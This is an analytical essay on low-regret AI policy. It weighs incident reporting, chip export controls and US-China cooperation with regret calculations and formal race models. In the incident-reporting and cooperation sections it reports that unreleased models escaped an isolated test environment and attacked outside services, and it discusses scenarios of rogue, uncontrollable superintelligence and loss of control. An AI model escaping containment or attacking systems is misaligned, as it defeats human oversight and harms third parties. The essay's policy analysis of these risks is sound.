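Sometimes a government has to pay to create the option to act later. Devpolicy's *Getting real about adaptation to climate change* gives the example of a government that buys the extra land for a dike now and builds only once the need is clear. If the need never comes, the government can sell the land or use it for something else. It may be able to spend even less by buying only the right to purchase the land later.

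Preparation for an international agreement on AI has the same structure. Suppose that preparing costs 5 and makes possible a later agreement worth 100 if the danger proves real. If the danger isn't real, or states fail to agree, the 5 is lost. Write p for the chance that the danger is real and q for the chance that states then reach an agreement. The expected gain is

100pq − 5,

so preparation pays when p times q is more than 5%.

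| Chance of agreement if the danger is real | Preparation pays if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

Someone who thinks an agreement has less than a 5% chance should not prepare, even if the danger is certain. So a person can take the danger seriously and still oppose the spending.

The calculation assumes that no agreement is possible without preparation. If states would have a 15% chance of agreeing anyway, and preparation raises it to 25%, then preparation adds only 10 percentage points, and the danger has to be more than 50% likely for preparation to be worthwhile. Governments also have to recognise the danger in time. Even if no agreement is possible without preparation, if 25% is the chance of agreement when governments recognise the danger in time, and they do so only half the time, the overall chance is 12.5% and the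 danger has to be more than 40% likely. If the research is also worth 2 for other reasons, p times q needs to exceed only 3%, and if it is worth more than 5, preparation becomes a no-regret policy.

Minimax regret does not use these probabilities. Under this rule, preparing is the better choice because its regret is at most 5, while not preparing has a regret of 95 if the danger is real and preparation would have led to an agreement. But if the danger is only 1% likely and the chance of agreement is 25%, preparing has an expected loss of 4.75, so a low-regret measure can be a poor bet. Small costs also add up. Twenty such measures would cost 100, as much as the agreement is worth.

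Option value can favour either waiting or acting early. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't recall the copies, so waiting to publish keeps that choice open. But waiting to regulate can close off choices if dangerous capabilities spread in the meantime. Climate adaptation poses a similar problem. In *Weathering climate change*, Fankhauser, Smith and Tol generally favour flexible systems and better information, but they treat infrastructure and coastal development separately, and consider precautionary adjustments there, because such investments last a long time and are almost irreversible.

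### The Institute for Progress and its 23 measures

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The signatories thought that AI companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would be dangerous. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the letter's claims in a report later that year.

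IFP finds real evidence that AI systems are taking over more of the research, but much less evidence on how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It defines pacing as a policy in which the government sets thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encourages any company that crosses one to move people and computing power into safety work, resilience or the wider use of existing AI. IFP doesn't think automation currently justifies pacing, but it wants the government to be able to carry it out.

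IFP proposes five criteria for measures to take now. A measure should

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries; and
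5. avoid setting up a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a version on the economics blog Noahpinion, presents the criteria as a way to make preparation "as targeted and low-regret as possible". If automated research turned out to be slow or harmless, some of the seven areas would be worth much more than others.

| Area | Measures | Example | Value if the danger proves small |
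|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Mandatory incident reports | Lessons from ordinary accidents |
| Government capacity | 3 | At least $84 million a year for the federal AI testing centre, CAISI | Expertise for other AI policy |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines with thresholds for dangerous research | Little, at little cost |
| Verification technology | 6 | A pilot data centre whose work outsiders can check | Some, if companies use it to prove other things about their models |
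| Resilience | 2 | Finding and fixing flaws in open-source software | High, because hackers and pandemics exist anyway |
| Extending the US lead | 7 | Tighter chip export controls | Disputed |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China | Little, at little cost |

The third criterion is the closest to a regret test, and a measure can meet it by passing either of two tests. The first is having clear benefits in the mild scenario, which makes a measure no-regret in roughly the IPCC's sense, at least for that scenario. The second is costing little, which makes it low-regret in the sense of *Degrees of Change*. Resilience probably passes both tests. If an explosion in AI capabilities never happens, guidelines for managing one would pass only because they cost little.

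None of the five criteria compares a measure with the best policy available if the danger is real, so they limit what a government loses by preparing too much but not by doing too little. This is the weakness of the storm warnings. If automated research became dangerous before the thresholds were ready, a government that had only prepared would have a large regret, and IFP itself warns that the acceleration could come quickly and with little warning. People who want binding limits now can accept nearly everything on the list and still think the list is badly inadequate.

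IFP reasonably answers that slowing AI could delay cures and economic growth, and that a government that waited until a crisis might adopt a crude measure, such as the proposed ban on new data centres. Preparation makes a more targeted response possible. These reasons support the list as a first step, but they don't make stopping there a low-regret choice.

Many of the items cost a government very little. Besides the money for CAISI, IFP wants $80 million a year for early detection of new pathogens, and it cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a small, highly secure data centre. The budget hardly matters for other items, such as IFP's proposal that Congress make it easier to build power plants and data centres. This construction would be useful if AI is beneficial, but if rapid progress is itself the danger, it could bring that danger sooner. IFP argues that more American computing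 power gives the United States more time to manage the risks, and it also uses this argument to support export controls.

### Steps for every strategy and capabilities for every crisis

RAND researchers use the label more broadly. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes six archetypal strategies that the United States could follow and ends with "several no-regret steps" that could form the initial foundations of a comprehensive strategy. Because these steps come before the choice of strategy, the natural test is whether each would be useful under all six. This checks steps against strategies rather than futures, so a step could pass and still do badly in a future that none of the strategies was designed for.

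In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. Their strategy combines robustness with option value. It aims neither to win nor to slow the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. They recommend, among other things, making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities. Resilience threatens nobody, but a rival may respond to new military countermeasures by building more weapons, so countermeasures may carry more regret than resilience.

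Resilience also has some support from futures that are neither harmless nor catastrophic. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) considers four such scenarios, in which AI accidents do different amounts of damage. In these scenarios, even a modest advantage in resilience could give a country a decisive competitive edge over time. A debate that considers only a mild and a disastrous future would miss this benefit.

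*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest attempt to turn "no-regret" into a score. Its method looks for capabilities that a government would need in many different crises and, like RDM, doesn't start from a forecast. Britain's experience illustrates the risk of planning around a forecast. Pandemic influenza was at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting preparations didn't allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. The method gives priority to capabilities that would either be valuable across many possible futures or protect against the most severe ones at low cost.

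They considered four kinds of crisis: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to concentrate power. To avoid picking only the most familiar cases, they described each crisis by three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and wrote a scenario for each of the eight combinations. This precaution made sense because 12 of the 15 scenarios in an earlier American planning exercise concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

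A capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing a model that a company has already deployed. For each scenario, raters record whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. The no-regret score is the share of scenarios in which the capability applies, is at least moderately effective and doesn't have the worst kind of side effects.

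Mengesha and colleagues found that mobilising government institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried, so they suggest a government might be able to act before it has settled its attitude to risk. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities decisive enough to stop the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed system, the highest score.

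This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The other rules all count a capability as soon as it is moderately effective, so they were likely to produce similar rankings. The order changed when the rule required more than moderate effectiveness. The team also rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and presents the numbers as an illustration of the method.

A larger panel of experts could improve the ratings, but the score still wouldn't be a full no-regret test. Every scenario is at least a national crisis, so the exercise doesn't include a future in which the preparations prove unnecessary. The ratings also leave out the cost of building a capability and keeping it ready, so a planner can't tell which protection against the worst scenarios is cheap. The method is more useful for finding gaps. In most cases the raters judged that a government couldn't use the capability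 in time unless it had prepared, and they found existing institutions weaker against loss of control and concentration of power than against biological and cyber attacks.

### Why incident reporting is an easy case

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. IFP supports new federal rules. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and require them to state whether it involved a model used only inside the company. Another, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover internal models shown to be capable of substantially speeding up or automating AI research.

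Reporting is useful even in a mild future because accidents are already happening. Companies can learn from each other's failures even if AI never automates its own research. In a dangerous future, early reports might be among the few warnings a government gets. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the risk of exposing commercial secrets or security flaws. Sending sensitive details only to the government reduces that risk. Congress can repeal the rule if it turns out to be useless.

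A voluntary system would be cheaper but may not last. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, expects existing voluntary information-sharing to be insufficient as transparency becomes more expensive for companies (CNAS, 2025). Companies have the strongest reason to stay quiet about their most embarrassing incidents, which are often the ones others most need to know about.

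A badly written rule could still do harm. If it makes companies report every minor malfunction, the agency may miss the serious ones, and if it punishes companies for what they find, they may look less carefully. The agency needs people who can understand the reports, so the measure depends partly on IFP's proposal to expand CAISI. The FRONTIER Act also contains much broader regulation, which IFP leaves out of its assessment, so the case for the reporting clause doesn't show that the whole bill is low-regret.

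Incident reporting alone would have large regret in a disaster, just as storm warnings alone would in a flood. But a government that requires reports can still adopt any other safety policy. For a measure like this, it is more useful to compare each possible package of policies with and without it. The measure is low-regret as an addition if it never makes a package much worse in any scenario. Incident reporting plausibly meets that standard. Export controls are harder to assess because they may change whether another policy on IFP's list can work.

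### Chip export controls and the chance of an agreement

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. IFP wants Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would extend the equipment controls to all of China for an important class of machines that print circuits with deep ultraviolet light. It also wants to close four gaps in the chip controls: approved sales of powerful chips such as Nvidia's H200, smuggling, production by foreign factories for companies that may be fronts for Chinese buyers, and access to American chips through cloud services.

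IFP argues that governments can control computing power more durably than any other input to AI development. It estimates that the United States can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but has only about 10 times as much to use because of gaps in the controls. IFP thinks tighter controls could add several months to the US capabilities lead of about eight months. American companies could then move computing power from automated research to safety and commercial uses, and the United States would have more leverage in negotiations.

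IFP also sees benefits if automated research never becomes dangerous. The lead would still help national security, and while chips are scarce, every chip sent to China is one an American organisation can't use. Better tracking of chips could make the government more willing to export them to allies. On this view, the controls pass the third criterion because they clearly help in the mild scenario, even though they aren't cheap.

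Whether the controls pass the second criterion depends on whose use of AI counts. Effective controls will slow the spread of AI in China. An American official may accept that, but someone who counts benefits to everybody will see a substantial loss if AI proves safe. The same measure can therefore have very different regrets in a payoff table for American policy and in one for the world.

Some critics reject the idea that AI competition is a race in which a few months' lead is so valuable. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that competition will look more like a marathon to spread AI through the economy. It contrasts this with a common view in national security circles that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will win. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for American restraint instead of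 an AI arms race. Neither argument rules out export controls, since computing power also matters for spreading AI. But if building artificial general intelligence first does not decide the competition, a short lead at the frontier is worth less, and the case for accepting serious diplomatic damage to secure it is weaker.

A more direct objection is that tighter controls may harden the rivalry. China's leaders could conclude that the United States wants to hold their country back permanently, and they might then invest more in their own chip industry and distrust any proposal to inspect data centres. The United States can lift export controls quickly, but doing so wouldn't undo a chip industry that China had built in response. IFP would reply that the equipment controls make such an industry much harder to build, and that China's limited production still relies on American and allied machines.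 This reply is good for the next few years but less convincing over a longer period, because the controls also give China a stronger reason to develop its own machines.

The earlier calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the danger is 30% likely and states have a 25% chance of agreement if it proves real. Preparation then has an expected gain of 2.5. If tighter controls lower the chance of agreement to 15%, the gain becomes a loss of 0.5, and IFP's diplomatic preparations are no longer worthwhile. If the controls give the United States leverage and raise the chance to 35%, the gain grows to 5.5. IFP and its critics can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about the controls, because they expect different reactions from China.

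The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI in September 2026, so the existing controls haven't made talks impossible. But the United States had also approved sales of the H200 to China, a gap in the controls that IFP wants to close, so the dialogue is only weak evidence about how China would respond to the stricter policy.

The extra time might not make AI safer either. A lead over China allows American companies to do more safety work, but it doesn't require them to, and they would still be competing with each other. Leaving the gaps open seems to have a large regret too, if no agreement is possible and China catches up while AI is dangerous. So both tightening the controls and leaving them alone have a large regret in some plausible future. Tighter controls may be the better policy, but they aren't low-regret under the strict test.

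How Congress writes the controls also affects their option value. IFP expects the controls to provide leverage, but they can do so only if the other side believes that the United States would relax them in return for something. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which IFP supports, would put restrictions on the most advanced chips into law, which could make it harder for a president to offer China access to those chips in a deal.

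## International cooperation on AI and the claim made for it

Whether chip controls make an agreement with China more or less likely depends partly on what the agreement would contain. International cooperation on AI could mean a telephone line for reporting accidents or a worldwide halt to development. The telephone line would cost a few salaries, while the halt could delay new medicines by years. Anyone who calls cooperation low-regret therefore has to say which kind they mean.

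### From an incident line to a worldwide halt

The table lists six options, roughly in order of how demanding they are. Preparatory cooperation restricts nobody's AI development. Binding limits are restrictions that states must obey and others can check. The entries are rough judgements because states have tried few of these arrangements for AI.

| Option | Group | Main cost | How easily states can undo it | What other states must do |
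|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Preparatory | A few staff, some embarrassment | Either side can stop using it | Admit accidents quickly |
| Shared testing methods | Preparatory | Experts' time, possible leaks of dangerous knowledge | Easy to stop, but nobody can take back what they shared | Explain how they test models |
| Joint verification research | Preparatory | Research money, possible exposure of security flaws | Same as for testing | Discuss which checks they would accept |
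| Agreement triggered by a capability threshold | Binding limits | Small before the trigger, perhaps large after it | Easy before the trigger, harder after it | Report reaching the threshold, then hold back |
| Limits with inspection | Binding limits | Delayed benefits, exposure of secrets | States can withdraw but can't recover lost time | Admit inspectors and obey the limits |
| Joint project or halt | Binding limits | The largest delay, or power concentrated in one laboratory | A halt can end, but shared knowledge stays shared | Give up their own most advanced work |

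An incident channel lets one government warn another that an AI system has escaped its developer's control. Suppose the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese bank instead. Officials in Beijing might have mistaken the attack for an American government operation, and a quick message could have kept them from retaliating. But a government may not want to admit a loss of control to a rival, especially while it is still working out what happened.

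Governments can share their methods for testing whether a model can, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon. Without shared methods, the United States and China could test the same model and disagree about whether it had exceeded a limit they both accepted. Sharing these tests is difficult because a good test for dangerous knowledge contains some of that knowledge.

Verification researchers look for ways to check how another country uses its computing power, ideally without seeing its models or data. Their work does little to reduce the danger directly, but few states would accept limits unless they could check that their rivals were complying too.

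Under an agreement with a capability threshold, states promise to act only once AI systems reach a stated level, such as doing most AI research without people. IFP thinks concrete thresholds could help people who disagree about the future to compromise. Someone who expects AI research to stay slow can accept the agreement because they believe its limits will never apply. But the promise is hardest to keep once the threshold is reached, because the first state to cross it would have a powerful system and a good reason to deny having crossed it. Drawing up common thresholds as guidelines is still only preparation, whereas a treaty that obliges states to slow down at the threshold is a binding limit, even if it never takes effect.

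*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, published by the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), makes a stricter conditional proposal than IFP's. IFP's pacing would begin only after a company had crossed a threshold. Under the CIGI proposal, scientists would define thresholds, and developers would need authorisation before starting any work above them. Nobody anywhere could build AGI or artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far above human level, until a legitimate process had judged the global risk tolerable.

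An earlier CIGI paper describes the institutions that could run such a system. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a treaty in two layers. A framework convention would state shared aims and procedures, and separate protocols would contain the specific duties, much as the Kyoto Protocol followed the 1992 climate convention. A protocol on public safety could sort AI into four tiers:

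- low-risk AI, which needs no internationally coordinated regulation;
- higher-risk AI, which needs a licence under common safety standards;
- very high-risk AI, which developers may build and run only inside an international joint laboratory; and
- AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity, which nobody may build until there are sufficient safety measures.

A council would make the political decisions, a scientific commission would advise it, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. A small group of states could begin, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the protocol to apply to every country eventually, because any country outside it could expose all the others to the risk.

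If nearly all AI turns out to be low-risk, these tiers would restrict very little. But regulators would have to place a system in a tier before anyone built it, when even its developer may not know what it will be able to do. A cautious regulator could put many harmless systems in the upper tiers.

The convention would also cover access to AI in poorer countries and the sharing of profits from AI. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think states and companies will more readily accept and honour commitments to share if they make them before the gains arrive. These provisions would be most useful if AI proves beneficial. They would lower the convention's regret for the world more than for the United States, which would probably be one of the countries paying.

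### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China held their first AI dialogue under their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The passages of their statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, apart from the American statement's use of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

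The two sides confirmed the next exchange for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, but it is unclear whether they met.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would bring the talks closer to limits. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out ten days before the planned meeting that public statements don't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

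Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and for now neither country can check whether the other is keeping to it.

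Trump's position leaves some room for preparation but very little for binding limits. He opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026). Xi has called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always remains under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). Xi has more reason than Trump to want restraint, since China is behind in AI.

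The dialogue could also end for reasons unrelated to AI. It is part of the trade consultations, and the two countries' tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expect Beijing to respond to further restrictions with its own, and one thinks Trump is less able to deliver on his promises since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Because preparatory cooperation is easy to undo, the countries give up little by trying it, but a quarrel over tariffs could also end the talks just as they were becoming useful.

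Several countries' AI institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. China has a similar institute but is outside the network. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can impose limits on a state. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but states have not created one.

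Some people in the industry and Congress want more. In their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked for tools that would be preparatory cooperation, although governments would presumably build them to use them one day. IFP complains that the letter is general enough to cover many different policies. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, goes much further and wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

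### The argument in four premises

The argument that cooperation is low-regret needs four premises:

1. Cooperation helps greatly if AI proves dangerous.
2. It costs little if AI does not.
3. Governments can persuade rival states to take part and keep their word.
4. States can start cooperating in time, and can stop if they turn out not to need it.

An example with invented numbers shows what each premise contributes. The table gives payoffs relative to doing nothing in three futures, one where AI is mild and two where it is dangerous.

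| Policy | AI mild | AI dangerous, rivals comply | AI dangerous, rivals cheat | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare, then add limits if needed | −5 | 80 | −10 | 20 |
| Binding limits now | −60 | 100 | −20 | 60 |

Preparation is the minimax regret choice on these numbers. The gains of 80 and 100 hold only if limits would reduce the danger, and the loss of 5 holds only if preparation has little downside when AI is mild. If rivals were certain to cheat, the column where they comply would no longer apply, and doing nothing would have no regret.

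Timing matters just as much. If governments finished preparing only after the disaster, the gain of 80 would become a loss of 5. Preparation would then have a regret of 105, slightly worse than doing nothing, and binding limits now would have the lowest maximum regret, at 60. The preparatory body must also be able to stop, because if it went on to restrict harmless AI, the loss would rise from 5 towards 60.

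The argument that cooperation is a low-regret policy can rely on one kind of cooperation to show that the benefits are large and another to show that the costs are small. Talks and shared tests cost little and are easy to stop, but they don't prevent a disaster unless they lead to stronger measures. Limits with inspection might prevent one, but they could be expensive if AI's effects turn out to be mild, and rivals have more reason to refuse them. A policy can have the benefit of limits at the cost of talks only if the talks would produce limits once the danger became clear.

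### Who argues for cooperation, and how strongly

Brian Tomasik made an early case for cooperation in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He thought governments would probably end up controlling AI development and that hostility between them would make it more dangerous. Countries in a race may neglect safety to improve their chance of winning, and are more likely to treat AI as a weapon. His suggestions included better verification, stronger treaties and research into what causes arms races.

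Tomasik was asking how people should spend charitable money, not claiming that cooperation was low-regret. He suspected that direct technical research on AI safety had a higher expected value than promoting cooperation. If he was right, a donation to diplomacy might do some good and still have a large regret.

He also considered whether talking about an AI arms race might alert governments to what they could win and so start the race earlier. He thought this was probably not a serious risk, because powerful AI was already familiar from popular films and because governments couldn't plan verification for a technology they knew nothing about.

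His evidence on whether agreements work was mixed. He quoted Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no arms control agreement had stopped the United States from making a technological change that it wanted and was able to make. As evidence that agreements can work, he cited the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. He also hoped that governments would think about the problem decades ahead, when they could give negotiations time to work without losing much ground. That was more realistic in 2013, when researchers seemed to do most AI work in public. If the United States now paused for a year to negotiate and China did not, it could lose its entire eight-month lead.

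CIGI makes the stronger claim that managing the risks of AI will probably require significant international cooperation, including between rival powers. After a one-day workshop with officials, researchers and industry representatives, Cass-Beggs and da Mota described five scenarios for 2030, along with their implications and possible responses.

| Scenario | Implications | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
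| AI stall: today's capabilities, easier to control | Rapid growth, misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious precipice: advanced AI short of AGI, mostly controllable | Economic transformation, gradual disempowerment of humans | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition: two or more controllable ASIs | Exponential growth, very fast AI-driven war | International cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict |
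| Hyperpower: one controllable ASI | Exponential growth, global tyranny | International cooperation to ensure that ASI serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI: one or more uncontrollable ASIs | A threat to human existence | International cooperation to prevent the development of uncontrollable ASIs |

International cooperation is the response in all three superintelligence scenarios, but it calls for a different policy in each, so its recurrence does not by itself show that it is robust. Rivals who each control an ASI might need arms control, such as limits on AI in military decisions. If one country has the only ASI, the others need some way to influence how it uses the system, and they may have little to bargain with. Preventing an uncontrollable ASI means stopping people from building it. A treaty written for one of these situations could be almost useless in another.

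The table also doesn't test the same response in every scenario, which a regret calculation would require. In the stall scenario, CIGI recommends adoption and cyber defence, but the table doesn't show how much a country would lose by having signed a treaty restricting advanced AI. It has no scenario in which superintelligence arrives and proves safe, where a country would probably lose the most from limits. As in the Inland Empire study, the share of scenarios isn't a probability, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose them to bring out neglected security risks.

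CIGI's advice on first steps is closer to the low-regret argument. It recommends that governments develop "building blocks" for cooperation alongside national AI programmes. If the leading powers are unwilling, it wants other countries to do the groundwork so that those powers could join later. This doesn't require the United States or China to slow down yet. But CIGI also wants the world to prevent AGI and ASI until they are safe enough, and CIGI would need a separate argument to call that low-regret.

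IFP comes closest to making the low-regret argument, and it makes the weakest claim about the benefits of cooperation. It says that managing the risks of automated AI research "may benefit from international cooperation", and it wants preparation in case those risks grow substantially. One reason is that the American lead won't last forever, partly because the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold each year, so Chinese companies may later face the same dangers. The other is that the dangers cross borders, which gives both countries an interest in discussing them.

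Its recommendation 22 is that the United States use its existing dialogue with China to develop common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. The two countries would also begin to discuss which verification technologies they might use and whether to check each other or bring in a third party. IFP points out that American and Chinese companies both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and that the United States and the Soviet Union found ways to verify nuclear agreements without trusting each other. The Seoul commitments show that companies in both countries will sign common guidelines, but they are weak evidence that either government would obey a limit that required sacrifices.

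IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign computing power that don't depend on China's consent. This monitoring would be useful even if the talks failed, and could help to check an agreement if they succeeded, although China might see it as spying.

In Recommendation 23, IFP proposes that the network of AI institutes work with China and other non-members on the same guidelines and on verification. One reason is that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power abroad. IFP describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the best current Chinese model. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained it on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. If this is true, inspectors who could visit only American and Chinese data centres would have missed the training.

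## The benefit of cooperation if advanced AI proves dangerous

The first premise of the low-regret argument is that cooperation helps greatly if AI proves dangerous. Its defenders usually argue that competitors in a hurry take less care, so an agreement that eased the pressure to hurry would remove much of the danger. How much such an agreement helps depends on why AI is dangerous. If careful developers could build it safely and careless ones couldn't, easing the competition would help directly. If nobody yet knows how to build it safely, cooperation would help only by keeping everyone from building it until researchers had learned how to make it safe.

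### A race in which nobody wants a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

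A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e stands for enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ stands for how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety, so a team gains little by skimping when μ is large.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to a rival. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore

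1 − μ/(en)

if μ is less than en, and zero otherwise. More teams and more enmity raise the danger.

The chance of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when each team knows only its own capability, and 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when every team's capability is public. These two formulas also hold only for small μ, and longer ones apply for larger μ. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
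|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to take risks. Adding teams almost always makes disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. For example, when μ, which measures how much skill matters, is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

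In the model, preparatory cooperation can increase the danger, because talks and shared tests reveal how far each side has got. Two bitter rivals who know nothing about each other's progress have a 50% chance of disaster. If they tell each other everything and stay just as hostile, the chance rises to 67%. Sharing makes them safer only if it also brings their enmity below about 0.63. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust. The United States and China also already know something about each other's progress, since IFP can estimate the American lead at eight months, so shared testing would reveal less than it would have in 2013.

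Nobody has measured μ or e, so the percentages aren't estimates for any real race. The model also assumes that skipping precautions makes a team faster and a disaster more likely, so it can't be evidence for either claim. But it shows that teams who all want to avoid a disaster can still choose to run a high risk of one. It also suggests that building trust between teams or merging them could reduce that risk.

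### The trap in the case for racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two assumptions held by supporters of an American race to ASI. The first is that whichever state builds ASI first would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. The case for racing needs both, because coming second would be tolerable without a decisive advantage, and no rival would be racing if states didn't understand the stakes. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, because a state would have to avoid war, loss of control and concentrated power to win.

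War comes first because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. It might try a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, hoping to avoid a full war. Katzke and Futerman describe three ways the racing state might avoid being attacked. The rival might not realise what ASI would mean, but then it would not be racing. The racing state might keep its project secret, which is hard when it needs huge data centres. Or the rival might expect to win, which requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

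They take no position on how likely people are to lose control of ASI in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes losing control both worse and more likely. A system that could overpower the armies of great powers would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. Such an advantage also probably requires progress too fast for rivals to match, which leaves little time to develop methods of control.

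Even if the developers kept control of an ASI, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies. That would make a coup much easier, so an American victory could end the democracy that supporters of the race want to protect. The same worry applies to an international joint laboratory, but not to a halt.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does. In a trust dilemma, a state does best to do whatever its rival does, whether that is holding back or racing. Their illustrative payoffs, interpreted to fit this description, are 10 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one races. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10p from holding back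 and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better when p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore think even imperfect verification could be enough.

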